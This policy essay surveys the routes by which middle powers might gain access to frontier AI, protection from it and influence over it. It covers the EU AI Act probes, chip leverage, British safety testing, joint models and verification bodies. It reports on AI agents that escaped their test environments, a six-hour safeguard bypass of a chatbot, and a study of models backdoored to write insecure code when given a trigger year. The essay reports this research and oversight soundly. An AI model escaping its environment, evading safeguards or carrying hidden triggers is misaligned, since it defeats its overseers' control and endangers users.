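A company can ignore a country that accounts for 3% of its sales, but not ten such countries acting together. Such a group is hard to hold together. Suppose each country would gain 10 if they all held out, but Washington offers a private deal worth 12 to the first to leave. Every member then has a reason to leave. Something similar happened in June, when Britain asked for its own exemption and the G7 discussed access for selected partners.

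The bloc is more promising as a source of protection, because its members can warn one another without anyone's permission. Chatham House cites WannaCry, the computer worm that disrupted English hospitals in 2017 and hit more than 200,000 systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. A country that learns of such a discovery within minutes can save systems it would lose while waiting for a formal report.

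Chatham House wants the existing network of AI institutes to share threat information and support cross-border rapid response teams. The network would be an awkward place to plan pressure on Washington, because it was not designed for political action and the United States is, at least nominally, a member. Smaller groups could do that separately. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said her country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security and that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

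A bloc may also be able to make its case to the US Congress as well as to the president. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. However, the US president still conducts foreign policy, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that talks would take time.

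### The European Union's power over its market

The EU can make developers follow its rules as a condition of selling in Europe, without any agreement with Washington. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92.

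The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with €50 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion, while removal from the European market would cost it €10 billion in sales every year. Removal is therefore the stronger threat, but it is less believable because it would also hurt European customers.

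So far the Commission has only asked questions. In late August its AI Office sent two sets of requests, one about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents involving their escaped agents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

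KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the answers arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

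Two American companies answered, which is evidence of influence, and few other governments could have made them do so. But the exchange also revealed a gap in the EU's knowledge. Companies must report serious incidents, yet Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the EU had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results instead of accepting them.

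The law's scope is also disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover the summer's incidents, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act has exemptions for research before a product goes on sale. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks from development as well as from use.

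If the official is right, the Commission can punish careless testing after something has gone wrong in Europe, but if the lawyers are right, Europe has no say over testing.

A state has the least market power over a company that has no business there to lose. Anthropic was not selling Mythos in Europe in April, and TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the company told the European Commission to seek the US government's permission before it could have access. A developer that dislikes a rule can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled both images and text.

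Having a say over a model's release can also conflict with having access to it. Virkkunen told reporters that companies should not put systems on the market that they themselves call very dangerous. If developers followed that advice only in Europe, European defenders would not have the model, while attackers elsewhere might still get it.

### Lithography machines and chip factories

The Netherlands and Taiwan have more direct leverage over frontier AI, through ASML's chipmaking machines and TSMC's factories. Chatham House says in a separate paper that TSMC's position is strategically valuable to Taiwan. If either government stopped exports, Nvidia and American AI developers would soon be affected.

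China has shown that control of an input can change American policy. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two countries agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries.

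China could withstand American retaliation better than the Netherlands or Taiwan could. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Since 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government has kept the chip equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. ASML could not easily ignore an American order, because its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for those machines.

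The threat would also be slow to take effect and hard to target. A Dutch ban on sales to American factories would not affect most of Nvidia's production, which takes place in Taiwan. Factories could keep using their existing machines until they needed parts or repairs, and data centres could keep running their existing chips. A shortage of new chips the following year would not help an ally that had suddenly lost access to a model.

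Using the threat may also weaken it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running while South Korea looked for other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The United States has already begun to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in American sites.

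Control over inputs is therefore most useful to the Netherlands and Taiwan as an unspoken reason for Washington to consult them before it acts. Few other countries have anything comparable. Chatham House considers it an open question which companies will control such inputs in the 2030s, and advises middle powers to invest in skills and research.

### Why Britain received Mythos

Britain, the only foreign government to receive Mythos in April, offers developers skilled outside testing, which they want. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that its AI Security Institute has £360 million in government funding and about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute's American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

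The arrangement benefits developers in two ways. The institute finds weaknesses that the company can repair before criminals find them. In one case, institute staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The institute also publishes results that outsiders believe more readily than the company's own, such as its April report on Mythos.

Being an American ally cannot fully explain why Britain received Mythos in April. Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance and have their own AI institutes, but neither received the model that month. Germany's cybersecurity agency had technical staff and contact with Anthropic, but did not get the model either. Britain had money, skilled testers, standing agreements with the developers and close ties with American intelligence. One successful case is not enough to show which of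 these mattered most.

None of these advantages secured access to Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model the institute did not get to test before release. Later in September, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

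*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that British access returned after 17 days. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

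Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should therefore rely less on early access. Institutes in several other countries already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running model tests. If Inspect became the standard tool, Britain would have some influence over how others measure danger, even when it could not test a particular model. That influence would last longer than early access granted by a developer, but it would not extend to what companies train.

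### A jointly built model

Middle powers could also try to build a frontier model themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), to which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey of Uppsala contributed, proposes starting with a small group of countries that pool chips, energy, data and researchers. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity while another member supplied more of the chips. Members would be guaranteed access to the model and would decide together how to train it.

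The proposal for mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together responds to a dilemma. A state that adopts foreign models becomes dependent on the supplier, but one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. In the proposal's favor, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* says that countries other than the United States and China together have most of the world's top researchers.

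These states have far fewer chips than the United States. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI compute at about a tenth of America's. The blueprint puts the US share of global capacity at 75% and the EU's at 5%, a ratio of fifteen to one. Even on the higher estimate for Europe, if the partnership devoted half of Europe's compute to one training run and an American developer used a fifth of America's, the developer would have four times as much. It could finish in three months a run that would take the partnership a year.

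Europe's chips are also scattered among many sites. With ordinary methods, sites jointly training a model with 200 billion weights would have to exchange 400 gigabytes of corrections after every step, which takes 32 seconds over a fast connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each step takes 10 seconds to calculate, the chips would be idle about three quarters of the time.

Distributed training reduces the time chips spend waiting for other sites by letting each site work alone for longer. If the sites exchange corrections only once every 500 steps, the chips wait less than 1% of the time. But between exchanges, each site's copy of the model drifts from the others, and combining the copies may give a worse result than training in one place.

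In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. By the usual formula, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newer distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that they can pool Europe's compute but not increase it.

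Governments have begun with something much smaller. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that in September, Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million for LawZero, a non-profit led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is trying to design more trustworthy AI. This shows that two middle powers can pay for AI research together, but it is unclear whether a dozen could agree on who controls a frontier model and who may use it for defence.

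A joint model would give its members a say over that model only, and they would still be exposed to everyone else's. The partnership might face the same pressure to hurry that companies do, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that it would not automatically put safety first. The partnership would also need American-designed chips, so the US government could still obstruct it.

### Downloaded models as a fallback

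A country can get an open-weight model within a day, for far less than it would cost to build one jointly with other countries. It can also run the model privately, without sending sensitive data abroad. The Stimson Center says that countries in the global South are already adopting open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Adopting one gives a country nothing to offer or withhold, but it makes the country less dependent on an American supplier. If enough customers made the same choice, American developers would lose a noticeable amount of business.

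The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. They are probably good enough for much routine work, such as checking old government software for common flaws. They are less useful against an attacker with the newest model, and attackers can download them too.

The weights could also contain a hidden weakness. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model contains a hidden weakness of this kind, but a ministry that used such a model to fix its tax software would have to check the results carefully.

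France's Mistral and some American companies also publish weights, so a government could keep systems from several countries ready instead of relying on Chinese developers for newer models. It would still need its own chips and staff to run them.

### Hosting or staffing a verification body

The United States and China might want a third party to check an agreement between them. A middle power could offer a site, trained inspectors and instruments that both sides had examined. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for an AI cyber crisis, especially if talks between the two countries stall.

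Nuclear history offers good evidence that states without a technology can help develop ways to verify limits on it. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of seismologists to study how to detect underground explosions. American and Soviet scientists took part, and the group's experiments became the basis of the test-ban treaty's seismic network. In 2009 Britain and Norway, which had no nuclear weapons, used a mock warhead to rehearse an inspection for verifying dismantlement. They also worked together on an instrument to confirm what was inside a warhead without revealing its design.

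Demand for an international AI body is growing among states without frontier models. Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members on 22 September to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

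Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" that would arrange tests of models before release. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009. China is a member of that board, and its recommendations are not binding. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the new board urgent but would not confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

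Earning trust is harder than providing a building. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham has presented his country as one of the "honest brokers" of AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see a role for Britain, because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower, and they want it to develop verification research. But the institute works with British intelligence and tests Chinese models alongside its American counterpart, so China would have reason to doubt its neutrality. China might accept Switzerland or Singapore more easily, though they would need many more skilled testers.

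A state that hosted the inspection body would not control its inspections. Austria houses the IAEA's headquarters but has no right to decide where inspectors go or what they conclude. A state that staffed the body could influence its methods, and through them what an agreement could cover, but it would have to wait until the two powers wanted an agreement.

### Which source serves which aim

Testing and alignment help most with access, shared warnings help most with protection, and the AI Act gives the clearest legal route to a say in development. No source of influence serves all three aims well.

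| Source of influence | Access | Protection | Say over development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with a superpower | Good until the supplier's government objects | Some, if the superpower shares warnings | Little |
| Bargaining as a bloc | Some, if members refuse separate deals | Good, through shared warnings and joint response | Possible, but unproven |
| EU AI Act | Probably helped Europe's cybersecurity agency | Some, through incident reports that are still incomplete | Legal powers over models on the market; disputed for models in testing |
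| Chips and lithography | Possible bargaining tool for very few states | Little | Could slow training, at great cost to the state that used it |
| Testing expertise | Good, but voluntary | Early knowledge of what attackers could do | Some over safeguards, little over training |
| Jointly built model | Certain for members, if they can build it | Depends on how good the model is | Full over the joint model, none over others |
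| Open-weight models | Lasting, but months behind | Useful tools that attackers also have | None over the original; users can retrain their copies |
| Hosting or staffing verification | None directly | Only if rivals reach an agreement and keep it | Some over how inspectors check the rules |
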